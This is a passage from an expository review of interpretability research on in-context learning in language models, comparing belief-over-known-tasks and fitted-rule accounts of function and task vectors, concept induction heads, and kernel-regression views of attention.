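
Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied where in the prompt these codes form in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and prompts that marked each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". They took the hidden state at each of these formatting tokens and patched it onto the same token in a prompt without demonstrations. For most tasks, only the state at the colon right before the answer restored the model's performance on the task, and states from the other tokens restored almost none of it.

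Yet a simple linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens once the model had processed one full demonstration. Vocabulary explains part of this, since prompts about capitals contain different words from prompts about verbs, but accuracy stayed high among tasks that shared a vocabulary. Information about the task is thus present throughout the prompt, but it takes a form that can drive the answer only where the model is about to answer, except that the colon after "Q" could also partly restore some tasks. The model seems to reassemble the code before each answer, which fits poorly with the idea that it keeps one running belief, or one set of fitted weights, and refines it token by token.

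Vectors from prompts with more demonstrations restored more accuracy on 12 of 14 simple tasks, as both accounts would predict. Adding demonstrations did not generally make the vectors longer; their length tended to fall in Gemma 3 and rose in some Qwen3 models. A raw total of log evidence or of gradients would normally grow, so the vectors look more like an average. This doesn't favor either account, because a posterior probability is bounded and gradient descent can average over its examples.

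The two exceptions were tasks in which the model had to count the colors or the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved substantially with more demonstrations, but vectors from 32-shot prompts recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. Something other than a single vector at a single position must carry part of what these demonstrations provide. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which would make it hard to trigger from one position.

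### Heads that oppose the correct answer

A function vector sums the outputs of many heads, which can hide opposing effects among them. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models on prompts that labeled pairs of digits A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether their sum exceeded 7. Some task-sensitive heads, which the paper calls writers, supported the correct label, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

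In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the writer heads lowered the log odds of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the canceller heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups together changed almost nothing, so an experimenter who ran only that test might have concluded that these heads were irrelevant.

A change in the models' general preference for A or B could produce much of the accuracy gain, because the models started at only 55% to 61% on a two-way choice, and replacing the writers with their average outputs also raised accuracy on one of the two rule families. Todd and colleagues used a different procedure to select heads, so these may not be the same heads that make up a standard function vector. The heads' roles also depend on the task, since one group of cancellers supported the correct answer when the model had to produce antonyms.

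Heads that oppose a label can also be useful. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found about two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B that push against whichever label appeared most recently. Removing them nearly tripled the model's average margin in favor of the correct label, but left the model biased toward the latest label. Neither account of in-context learning predicts such heads, but they don't refute either one. They mean that a function vector summarizes the net effect of a group of heads, which may be quite different from what each head contributes.

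### Does a reusable code imply retrieval?

Function vectors offer an argument for retrieval. A vector extracted from prompts about other countries makes a model answer "Paris" when the query is "France". Those prompts never mentioned France or Paris, so the fact must be stored in the model's weights, not in the vector. The vector only selects which stored mapping to use. Todd and colleagues likewise describe a function vector as triggering a procedure rather than carrying it out.

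This is convincing for capitals, but it was never really in dispute there, because no learning algorithm could work out the capital of France from the capitals of other countries.

The general argument also depends on the false premise that only retrieval would produce a compact, reusable code. A fitted rule can be compact too, like the single slope in the regression example. Hendel and colleagues describe their task vector as the parameters of a function and the process that produces it as a "learning algorithm". Such a vector is about equally likely to exist under both accounts, so it provides little evidence for either.

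The choice of tasks also limits what these experiments can show. Todd and colleagues focused on antonyms, capitalization, capitals, translation into French, past tenses and plurals, all of which appear constantly in ordinary text. Most of the other experiments used similar tasks. Even the ambiguous prompts of Wang and colleagues only require a choice between known tasks, such as the past tense and copying. Their mathematical model, which reproduces the preference for unambiguous demonstrations, assumes only two possible tasks. If a language model retrieves known tasks and fits new rules only when it has to, all of these experiments would detect only retrieval.

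A fairer test would use mappings that a model could not have learned in pretraining. Gao and Gao come closest by labeling sentences with invented or arbitrary words. For example, "foo" might follow descriptions of pleasant evenings and "bar" might follow descriptions of bad meals. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found a mechanism that resembles a lookup table. At each label token, the model stores the label together with the class of the sentence before it. Heads in later layers then compare the class of the query with the stored classes and copy the matching labels.

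Two interventions support this description. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the effect on Qwen3-4B's answer passed mainly through the content that the later heads copy. When they replaced the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence from the other class, the effect passed mainly through the signals that determine where those heads attend. Replacing it with a sentence from the same class had almost no effect.

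This is learning in the sense used here, since nothing in pretraining connected "bar" with bad meals. But it doesn't look like gradient descent, and the new mapping is spread over the label tokens instead of being compressed into one code before the model processes the query. It most resembles copying from similar demonstrations, where similarity depends on a concept the model already had. When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, the same kinds of heads carried the part of the answer that followed the demonstrations, while the part that followed the words' ordinary meanings came from elsewhere in the network. So a single answer can combine a mapping from the prompt with associations from pretraining, and we can't tell from a function vector extracted from a familiar task how much each contributed.

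## Is a function vector a belief over known tasks or a fitted model?

A function vector from antonym prompts makes a model produce antonyms, but this effect doesn't show what the vector represents. It could encode a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for tasks the model already knows, or the result of fitting a new rule to the demonstrations. Two research teams have developed these interpretations into theories, using small transformers whose training tasks they controlled. Both studied task vectors, which are whole hidden states, rather than function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of selected attention heads.

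### Hidden states as mixtures of known tasks

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained separate networks on rolls of biased dice, on linear regression with six coefficients and on Markov chains with six states. In the simplest version, all of a network's training sequences came from three tasks, such as three particular dice. The sequences had no task labels, so the network had to infer the task from the tokens.

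They defined the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average hidden state late in sequences from task $k$, minus the average over all tasks. If the hidden state $h_t$ encodes a belief, it should be a mixture of these vectors:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at position $t$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector for the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are positive and sum to one. Under the belief interpretation, each weight equals the posterior probability of task $k$. With only two tasks, the task vectors are $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Their weighted sum is zero when the tasks are equally likely, and $0.9\theta - 0.1\theta = 0.8\theta$ when the first task has a posterior probability of 0.9.

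The weights followed the posterior. In a middle layer of the Markov chain network, they explained 98% of the variance in the true posterior, and the largest weight belonged to the most probable task at essentially every position. Random vectors of the same length explained 16%. A clustering method that used no task labels found the same task vectors, so the labels did not create the pattern. The mixture formula fitted worse in the last layers of the regression and Markov networks, where the hidden state increasingly encodes the next-token prediction.

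Yan and colleagues also replaced the weights with random ones and checked whether the output changed to the matching mixture of the three tasks' predictions. In the Markov network, the divergence from that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Treating the most likely task as certain gave 0.09, and exchanging two task vectors gave 0.14. The network therefore uses the weights and blends tasks instead of choosing one.

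However, that intervention can't distinguish a belief from a fitted rule. A network that gives even odds to the regression weights −1 and 1.5 predicts $0.25x$ on average, and so does a network that has fitted a single weight of 0.25. Similarly, a mixture of three dice gives the same prediction for the next roll as one die with the averaged probabilities. The stronger evidence for a belief is how the network's weights on the known tasks change as tokens arrive. They followed Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between tasks by a likelihood ratio at each step.

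### Where new tasks go

A network trained on only three tasks can do well in training just by choosing among them. Yan and colleagues therefore gave three main tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among as many as 1,024 minor tasks. With enough minor tasks, the networks also did well on new tasks, consistent with the diversity threshold discussed earlier. Adding minor tasks mattered mainly because it left less data for each. When each minor task kept the same share of the data, the Markov network still relied on retrieval with 256 minor tasks.

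As the number of minor tasks grew, the hidden states for new tasks moved out of the plane spanned by the three main task vectors until they were nearly perpendicular to it. This is weak evidence by itself, because most directions in a 128-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given plane. But the team also suppressed parts of the hidden state and measured how much of the benefit of context the network lost. A loss of 100% means context no longer helps, and a loss above 100% means the network does worse than it would without context.

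| Network | Plane suppressed: main tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: main tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

The team found the "other directions" by searching outside the plane for directions that most damaged predictions on minor tasks. It also subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times each component, which is harsher than removing the component. But random directions had only a 2–3% effect on new tasks, and the search used no data from the main tasks. This is good evidence that one network can handle stored and new tasks in separate parts of its hidden state.

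One reason new tasks leave the plane is that it has only two dimensions, while describing an arbitrary six-sided die takes five independent numbers. Yan and colleagues proved that when new tasks vary in many more ways than the plane has dimensions, a network can't predict them accurately from states near the plane. The proof assumes that small changes in the network's hidden state cause only small changes in its output, and it doesn't explain why the new states end up nearly perpendicular to the plane.

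The other directions encode running statistics of the sequence, such as how often each face of the die has come up. As with the urns and the regression problems, the ideal predictions from these statistics follow from Bayes' rule with a prior over all possible tasks. The two parts of the hidden state correspond to a narrow prior and a wide one. Their separation is evidence that the model learns tasks as well as retrieving them, but it doesn't show whether the model learns by gradient steps.

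### A task without a task vector

The mixture formula fails on a fourth problem, in which each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, like a longer version of "(()())". In the training sequences, the brackets appear in order, scattered among random digits. Identifying the string isn't enough to predict the next bracket, because the prediction also depends on how much of the string has already appeared.

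The network reached nearly the best possible loss, but its hidden state never settled into a fixed vector for each string. At positions that required matching distant brackets, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. The number of brackets still open left 58–84% of the variation unexplained. The full list of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, so the network had kept the history instead of compressing it.

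A model can therefore predict well in context without forming a task vector. The formula still held for Markov chains whose next state depended on up to ten previous states, so the problem seems to be dependence with no fixed limit on how far back it reaches. Nobody knows which tasks in ordinary language have this kind of dependence.

### The evidence from language models

Yan and colleagues then looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They computed task vectors for 12 familiar word tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French, and paired each task with an unnatural variant. In some variants, the correct answer was the first letter of the input or the input written twice. In others, it was the usual answer spelled backwards.

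Halfway through the networks, the space spanned by the 12 task vectors explained 51–70% of the variation in hidden states on the familiar tasks. On the variants, it explained at most 12% in 11 of the models. It explained 41% in the exception, Gemma-3-4B, but also 38% on ordinary prose. Subtracting that baseline leaves 32% for familiar tasks and 4% for the variants, so the model looks less exceptional, although its hidden states for the variants did not separate as clearly as in the other models.

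In a test with five of the tasks, the average weight on the correct task was between 0.94 and 0.96 after 20 demonstrations. The method makes such high weights likely even if they don't reflect a near-certain posterior, because each task vector is the average hidden state from other 20-shot prompts for the same task, and a new 20-shot prompt should land close to it. The low figures for the variants are also hard to interpret, because a familiar task that wasn't among the 12 might fall outside their space too. The geometry also doesn't track ability very closely. Llama-3-8B had a median accuracy of 8%, scored on the first token of the answer, yet the space explained 55% of its variation on familiar tasks.

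A test with personas comes closer to measuring a belief. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of statements that a certain kind of person might make, asked it for another, and tracked the weights on three persona vectors. When the statements were typical of a psychopath, the weight on that persona rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.40 after one, 0.60 after 16, 0.73 after 64 and 0.95 after 128.

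Yan and colleagues also mixed statements from two personas in prompts of 32 statements. The psychopathy weight rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathy statements, with a correlation of 0.985. They treat this as the counterpart of the intermediate beliefs in their small networks. But a posterior over which single persona is speaking should not behave this way. If each statement favored its own persona by just 2 to 1, then 24 psychopathy statements and 8 from the other persona would give odds of $2^{16}$, or about 65,000 to 1, so the weight should be almost exactly 1. A straight line looks more like an average over the statements. A Bayesian who expected mixed voices could also estimate their proportions, but estimating a continuous quantity is much closer to fitting a parameter than to choosing from a list.

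Yan and colleagues describe their evidence from language models as observational, and they did not steer these models with the persona vectors. The evidence for the belief interpretation is therefore only suggestive in language models, though it is strong in the small networks.

### A task vector as one averaged demonstration

On the other reading, the vector is compressed training data. Dong and colleagues develop this idea in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, starting from transformers with linear attention, which can take exact gradient steps on regression problems. They put each input and output in a separate token, with a blank token between them in place of the arrow in "hot → cold".

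They then worked out the solutions at which training could settle. In these solutions, the first layer joins each input to its output. It also fills the blank tokens with weighted sums of the demonstrations. Leaving out constants, the blank token before the answer receives

$$z = (X\beta,\; Y\beta)$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs, and $\beta$ lists the weights. The later layers carry out GD++, the modified gradient descent described earlier.

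If an experimenter injects $z$ into a prompt without demonstrations, the later layers treat it as a single demonstration with input $X\beta$ and output $Y\beta$. One gradient step from zero then gives the map

$$W' \propto (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

This map has rank one, so its prediction for every query is a multiple of $Y\beta$. In small linear transformers, injecting the vector worked about as well as giving one demonstration, as the theory predicts.

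The theory also gives these vectors a small role. Linear transformers did equally well with and without the blank tokens, so the vectors did not help them solve the regression problems. In the analysis, the vectors become useful only if training randomly drops tokens, in which case they serve as backup copies of the demonstrations. Dong and colleagues suggest that other disturbances, such as position encodings and normalization, create a similar need for backup copies in language models.

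### Why a rank-one map cannot swap two vectors

If an injected vector allows only a rank-one map, some tasks should be impossible for it. Dong and colleagues tested this with two-way tasks, in which the model must apply a mapping to some inputs and its inverse to others. For example, a prompt might contain "a → A, B → b, c → C", followed by the query "D". A linear map $W$ that solves such a task must send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$.

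For nonzero vectors, a rank-one map can do this only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. To prove it, write $W = ab^\top$. Then

$$y = Wx = (b \cdot x)\,a, \qquad x = Wy = (b \cdot y)\,a$$

Both vectors are multiples of $a$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $x = cy = c^2x$, so $c = 1$ or $c = -1$. Conversely, $W = xx^\top/\|x\|^2$ works when $y = x$, and its negative works when $y = -x$.

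Averaging the demonstrations is what destroys the information. Let $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = (0, 1)$, with one demonstration in each direction. A gradient step of size 1 on both demonstrations gives

$$yx^\top + xy^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the two vectors perfectly. If the demonstrations are averaged first, they become one demonstration that takes $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to itself. The fitted map then sends both $x$ and $y$ to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, exactly halfway between the two possible answers.

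### Two-way tasks in Llama-7B

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The table shows accuracy with full prompting, then with the injected vector.

| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
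| English and Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| "go" and "going" | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| "go" and "went" | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| "go" and "gone" | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Copying | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |

The letter task gives the clearest result. The vector worked for either direction alone, but its accuracy fell to 0.55 when the demonstrations included both, while full prompting stayed at 1.00. In these failures, the vector could still lead the model to the right letter, but not reliably to the right case.

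Accuracy with full prompting also fell on the translation and grammar tasks, to 0.54 for French and 0.52 for "go" and "went". A model that applied only one of the two directions could score about 0.5, so it isn't clear that Llama-7B had learned these two-way tasks even with all the demonstrations. The rows for letter case, "going" and plurals are better evidence of a gap between the vector and the full prompt.

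The exceptions were copying, which is $y = x$, and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as $y = -x$. They match these to the two cases the proposition allows.

### Does the failure favor optimization?

The belief reading predicts the same failure. If a model represents "make uppercase" and "make lowercase" as separate tasks, a prompt with equal numbers of examples of each makes the two tasks equally likely. An average of the two task vectors would then produce the right letter, but in uppercase or lowercase at random, for an accuracy of about 0.5.

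This reading arguably explains the antonym result better. "Give the opposite" is one familiar task that works in both directions, so the model does not have to choose between tasks. The rank-one explanation would require the vectors for "hot" and "cold" to point in exactly opposite directions, which is implausible because both adjectives describe temperature and appear in similar sentences.

The rank-one theory also predicts failures that did not occur. All outputs of a rank-one map lie on one line, so the map can't send "a" to "A" and "b" to "B" unless the vectors for "A" and "B" both lie on that line. Averaging those two demonstrations would again produce an answer halfway between the letters. Yet the injected vector scored 0.91 on this one-way task, so Llama's computation can't literally be a rank-one map from inputs to outputs. The vector probably specifies a change of case, which later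 layers combine with the letter, still available in the query.

That explanation also accounts for the two-way failure. A fixed instruction to move toward uppercase is right for "a" and wrong for "B", whether it came from a belief or a fit. The model needs a change that depends on the query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) describes an approach of this kind, which uses ridge regression to learn how demonstrations shift a model's final hidden state. The shift is a linear function of the hidden state that the query produces without demonstrations, so it can in principle point one way for lowercase letters and the other way for capitals.

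Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, their method improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods. Accuracy was generally higher when the predictions from injected vectors were closer to those from full prompting. Their method has many more parameters than a single vector and needs extra example queries to set them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depending on the query. It still suggests that a fixed vector leaves out part of what the demonstrations contribute.

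Dong and colleagues tried to fix the problem by injecting a different vector at every arrow in a few-shot prompt. On their theory, this should remove the main obstacle, because even a second vector with different weights allows a rank-two map, which is enough for the swap in the example above. But in Llama-13B, the change improved accuracy on two-way tasks by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points over a single injected vector, reaching 72.5% with four demonstrations.

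The two-way failure is good evidence that one vector isn't the whole mechanism, but little evidence for optimization. The model scores 1.00 on switching case, so it must use something beyond the extracted vector, such as attention from the query to demonstrations with the same case.

### Identifying a family and fitting within it

A single network can combine a choice among known options with a fit to new data. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 input coordinates, divided into four groups of four. Only one group affected the outputs in each prompt, and its coefficients were new. The network could therefore learn the fixed list of groups during training, but it had to work out the coefficients from the demonstrations.

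Early in training, the hidden states for the four groups overlapped, and the network behaved as if all 16 coordinates might matter. The hidden states for one group then separated from the rest, and the network switched to fitting four coefficients for that group alone. By the end of training, the hidden states for all four groups were separate, and the network fitted four coefficients for each. Four noise-free demonstrations can be enough to determine the coefficients when the group is known, but it can take up to 16 when it isn't.

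Han and colleagues confirmed that the network used these codes by replacing a middle layer's activations with a group's average. The error fell when the average came from the correct group and rose when it came from another group. An average over prompts with different coefficients can't contain the coefficients of any one prompt, so the useful part of it must be the identity of the group. The network has to get the coefficients from the demonstrations in some other way.

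Han and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of linear, sparse linear, leaky ReLU (a line with a bend in it) and quadratic regression. It learned all but the quadratic kind, but the hidden states for the different kinds overlapped heavily. When they removed attention heads one at a time, they found that the three learned kinds relied on many of the same heads. A network may not need separate representations for tasks that it solves in the same way. If so, task vectors would mark where the computation has to differ between tasks, and their absence would not mean that the model had failed to learn.

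Han and colleagues' encoder-decoder account divides in-context learning into encoding the task and applying a matching procedure. They extended it to Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and OLMo models on grammar and binary arithmetic tasks, and found that models performed better when the task was easier to identify from their hidden states. Finetuning early layers improved performance more than finetuning late ones, which suggests that identifying the task was often the harder part.

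In other cases, the two readings describe the same numbers. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers regression tasks that vary along only a few directions of a large input space, which the paper terms the concept subspace. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the posterior mean of the coefficients along those directions is again the ridge regression solution, however many irrelevant directions the inputs have. A vector containing these coefficients would therefore be both the mean of a belief and a fitted model.

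Tang and colleagues looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B, using prompts about several kinds of factual relation. They corrupted the demonstrations to remove any consistent relation, then restored part of the hidden state from an intact prompt. Restoring 68 to 73 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and restoring all the others recovered none. Inserting the same part from a prompt about another relation moved the answers toward that relation, while random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

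These results show that the recoverable task information is compact, but they don't show whether the model infers continuous coordinates or picks a relation from a list. Llama had already learned the facts in pretraining, so selecting the relation would have been enough.

### Whether the small models are a good guide

Neither theory automatically applies to language models, and one of the most direct checks gave poor results. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained small GPT-2-style transformers with softmax attention on regression and other artificial tasks. In a three-layer network, injecting a task vector reduced the squared error on regression to about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. Full prompting reduced it further, and the vectors often contained information about particular inputs as well as the task.

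The vectors appeared only in prompts that had a special token at the start and nothing between each input and its output. When the prompts had a separate arrow token, like those Hendel and colleagues used with language models, Yang and colleagues found no sign of a task code at the arrow. The theory of Dong and colleagues places the task code there, so its account of how task vectors arise did not carry over to a slightly more realistic small network. The theory assumes linear attention, lets earlier demonstrations attend to later ones and restricts the form of the weight matrices, and any of these choices could explain the difference.

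Yang and colleagues suggest that a language model can use the arrow's ordinary meaning as a cue to summarize the task, whereas the arrow is just an extra position for a network trained only on numbers. If so, task vectors in language models depend partly on what the models learned from text, which regression experiments leave out. When Yang and colleagues added layers, the task information seemed to spread across them, and the vector at any one layer became less distinct. To get strong vectors at a chosen place, they had to add a term to the training loss that rewarded forming them.

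## What do concept induction heads add?

A task vector for translation into French doesn't contain the word to translate. To answer "dog →", a model must also carry the meaning of "dog" to the arrow, where it produces the answer. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that do this. They call these concept induction heads because they copy a whole word or name at once, while token induction heads copy one token at a time.

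### Scoring two kinds of copying

The word "waxwing" takes up three tokens: "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head would find the earlier "w" and copy "ax", then find "ax" and copy "wing". A head that copies the whole word should make "ax" more likely even before the model reaches the second "w".

Feucht and colleagues turned this difference into a score. Each prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by a name, then the same string followed by the first token of the name. In a corrupted version, they replaced the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, so the full name no longer appeared. They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before the repeated name, and patched it into the corrupted prompt. The head's concept copying score is the average increase in the probability of the name's second token, $c_2$:

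$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big]$$

Here $C$ is a set of 1,024 names. The token copying score replaces the names with random tokens and measures the increase for the first token, which the model predicts at the patched position.

A head that copied several arbitrary tokens at a time would also score well on names, so the team also measured the second token of random strings. In all four models tested, the largest effect of any head on these strings was at most a third of the largest effect on names. The two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so the two kinds of copying rely mostly on different heads. Token heads tend to attend to the next token to copy, while concept heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, where models usually gather its meaning.

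However, the patching effects are small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, though this was about ten times as much as the next-highest head. Disabling many heads together gives stronger evidence.

### Disabling each kind of head

For this test, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a list of ten foreign words followed by English translations of the first nine, and the model had to supply the tenth. In similar tests, it had to supply synonyms, antonyms, capitalized words or exact copies. The lists to copy contained either English words or random tokens.

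Disabling the concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. With the token heads disabled instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy English words in both cases, presumably because either kind of head can do it.

Disabling 32 token heads, out of 1,024 heads in total, also made Llama-2-7b paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. For example, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and reordered the rest of the sentence while roughly keeping its meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression, but the other models' versions of the code were wrong. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition that led a patient with a brain injury to read "canary" as "parrot".

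The separation is less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and the team suggests that the two mechanisms may be partly fused in Pythia. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, as one would expect if a token can stand for a whole meaning.

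Olsson and colleagues had already found a few heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also took part in translation, so some heads probably do both. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), which includes a census of what attention heads copy, also reports behavior consistent with two separate routes, but it has no ablations to test for them.

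### The word and the task

A head's concept copying score was weakly correlated with its function-vector score in every model, and in both Llama models the same head scored highest on both. Disabling either concept heads or function-vector heads harms translation, so Feucht and colleagues needed another experiment to tell their roles apart.

Researchers patched the outputs of attention heads from one translation prompt into another. When they patched the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, Llama-2-7b tended to change the word but keep the target language, producing the Chinese word for "child". When they patched the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model produced the German–Russian prompt's word in English instead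 of Russian.

The second result depended on the languages. Patching function-vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese prompt did not switch its output to Italian. Concept patching worked least well on the pair of prompts where function-vector patching worked best. Still, the experiments support the view that concept heads carry the word and function-vector heads carry the task to perform on it.

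Neither account of in-context learning predicts this division, but both are compatible with it. A model still needs the meaning of "dark" whether it has retrieved the task "give the opposite" or fitted a rule to "hot → cold" and "up → down". It copies the word from the prompt, using a representation of the word's meaning that it learned in pretraining. Copying the word doesn't select a task, and the experiments don't suggest that it reduces an error.

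Concept induction heads expand what a model can do by copying. A model that can copy meanings, not just tokens, can handle many words that it has to express differently, without fitting anything to the demonstrations. If it could copy only tokens, its success on those words would have to come from some other mechanism.

### Whether literal copying has to come first

Some concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token copying scores earlier in training, much like the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt saw develop from induction heads. Literal copying might therefore be a necessary first stage. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing much of the incentive to learn literal copying.

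Two models with a billion weights each were trained on the same text, but for one of them the loss excluded any token that completed a repeated pair. If "Harry Potter" had already appeared, a later "Potter" after "Harry" did not count. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, that model continued repeated random strings correctly 13% of the time, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random also scored about 94%, so having less training data does not by itself explain the drop in copying.

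By the end of training, the two main models had similar accuracy on 34 tasks that require more than copying (19.5% for the modified model and 20.6% for the ordinary one). Function-vector heads and concept heads still formed in the modified model. When the demonstrations never included the correct answer, the modified model did better (22.1% against 15.1%). Şahin and colleagues conclude that some of the ordinary model's success came from copying answers from the demonstrations. That comparison is a little unfair on tasks with few possible labels, because a prompt that never shows the right label would mislead a sensible learner too.

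The modified model could still copy to some extent, and both models were weak, averaging 6% and 4% on translation. So the experiment shows that other kinds of in-context learning don't need the usual sudden onset of literal copying, but it doesn't show whether a model could do without token induction heads entirely.

### Copying as a weighted average

Copying from similar demonstrations, the third possibility described earlier, can be written as a formula. A head averages the labels $y_i$ of the earlier inputs $x_i$, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the query $x$:

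$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

This is kernel regression, where the kernel $K$ measures similarity. Softmax attention has the same form when the head copies labels and $K$ is the exponential of the attention score. The model learns the kernel in pretraining, which is why it treats an apple as more similar to a plum than to a hammer.

The matching and the copying can each be literal or semantic. In Feucht and colleagues' scoring prompts, a random string repeated exactly, so the match was literal, but the copied item was a meaning. The circuit that Gao and Gao found for invented labels matches sentences by meaning and copies the exact label.

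The earlier match between one gradient step and kernel smoothing, which used the dot product as its measure of similarity, extends to other kernels. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, considered gradient descent on a whole function $f$ instead of a list of weights. One step on the squared loss gives

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + \eta \sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\, K(x, x_i)$$

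If $f$ starts at zero, the first step gives $\eta \sum_i y_i K(x, x_i)$, which is the numerator of kernel regression multiplied by the step size $\eta$. The denominator is the same for every label, so if the similarities are positive, a copier and a learner that takes one gradient step from zero always choose the same label.

Cheng and colleagues proved that attention layers can carry out these steps when the attention function is a kernel. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) makes a similar connection for softmax attention, using the kernel $e^{x \cdot y}$. With enough layers, the predictions of Cheng and colleagues' construction can also approach the Bayesian answer if the kernel matches the random process that generated the labels.

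As with the linear layer, kernel regression and gradient descent can give different answers from the second step onward. Suppose a prompt contains "plum → zib" and nine tools labeled "mork", followed by the query "apple". Let the similarity be 0.8 between two fruits or two tools, 0.1 between a fruit and a tool, and 1 between an item and itself. The copier gives "zib" a weight of 0.8 and "mork" a weight of $9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, so it outputs "mork".

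For gradient descent, let "zib" be 1 and "mork" be −1, with a step size of 0.1. After the first step, the prediction for the apple is −0.01, which also means "mork". The predictions are −0.73 for each tool and 0.01 for the plum, so the plum has by far the largest error. The second step mainly corrects that error and raises the prediction for the apple to 0.04, which means "zib".

An unbalanced prompt like this could help distinguish the two algorithms, but only if the experimenter knows the kernel. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that a softmax layer can learn how narrowly to focus its attention on similar inputs. Doubling the attention scores squares the weights in the example, giving 0.64 for "zib" and $9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$ for "mork". The copier then answers "zib" without a second step. Linear attention can't make this adjustment, since doubling its scores doubles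 every weight.

There is some evidence that language models use a weighted average of the labels in their prompts. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, averaged the labels in movie-review prompts using the attention weights of single heads in GPT-J. For some heads, the result matched GPT-J's prediction up to 89.2% of the time and the correct label up to 86.4%. GPT-J was right on 89.6% of reviews, and two predictors with those accuracies would agree on about 79% of a two-label test even if their errors were unrelated. The match is therefore better than chance but less impressive than it first appears, especially since the researchers could pick the best heads out of hundreds.

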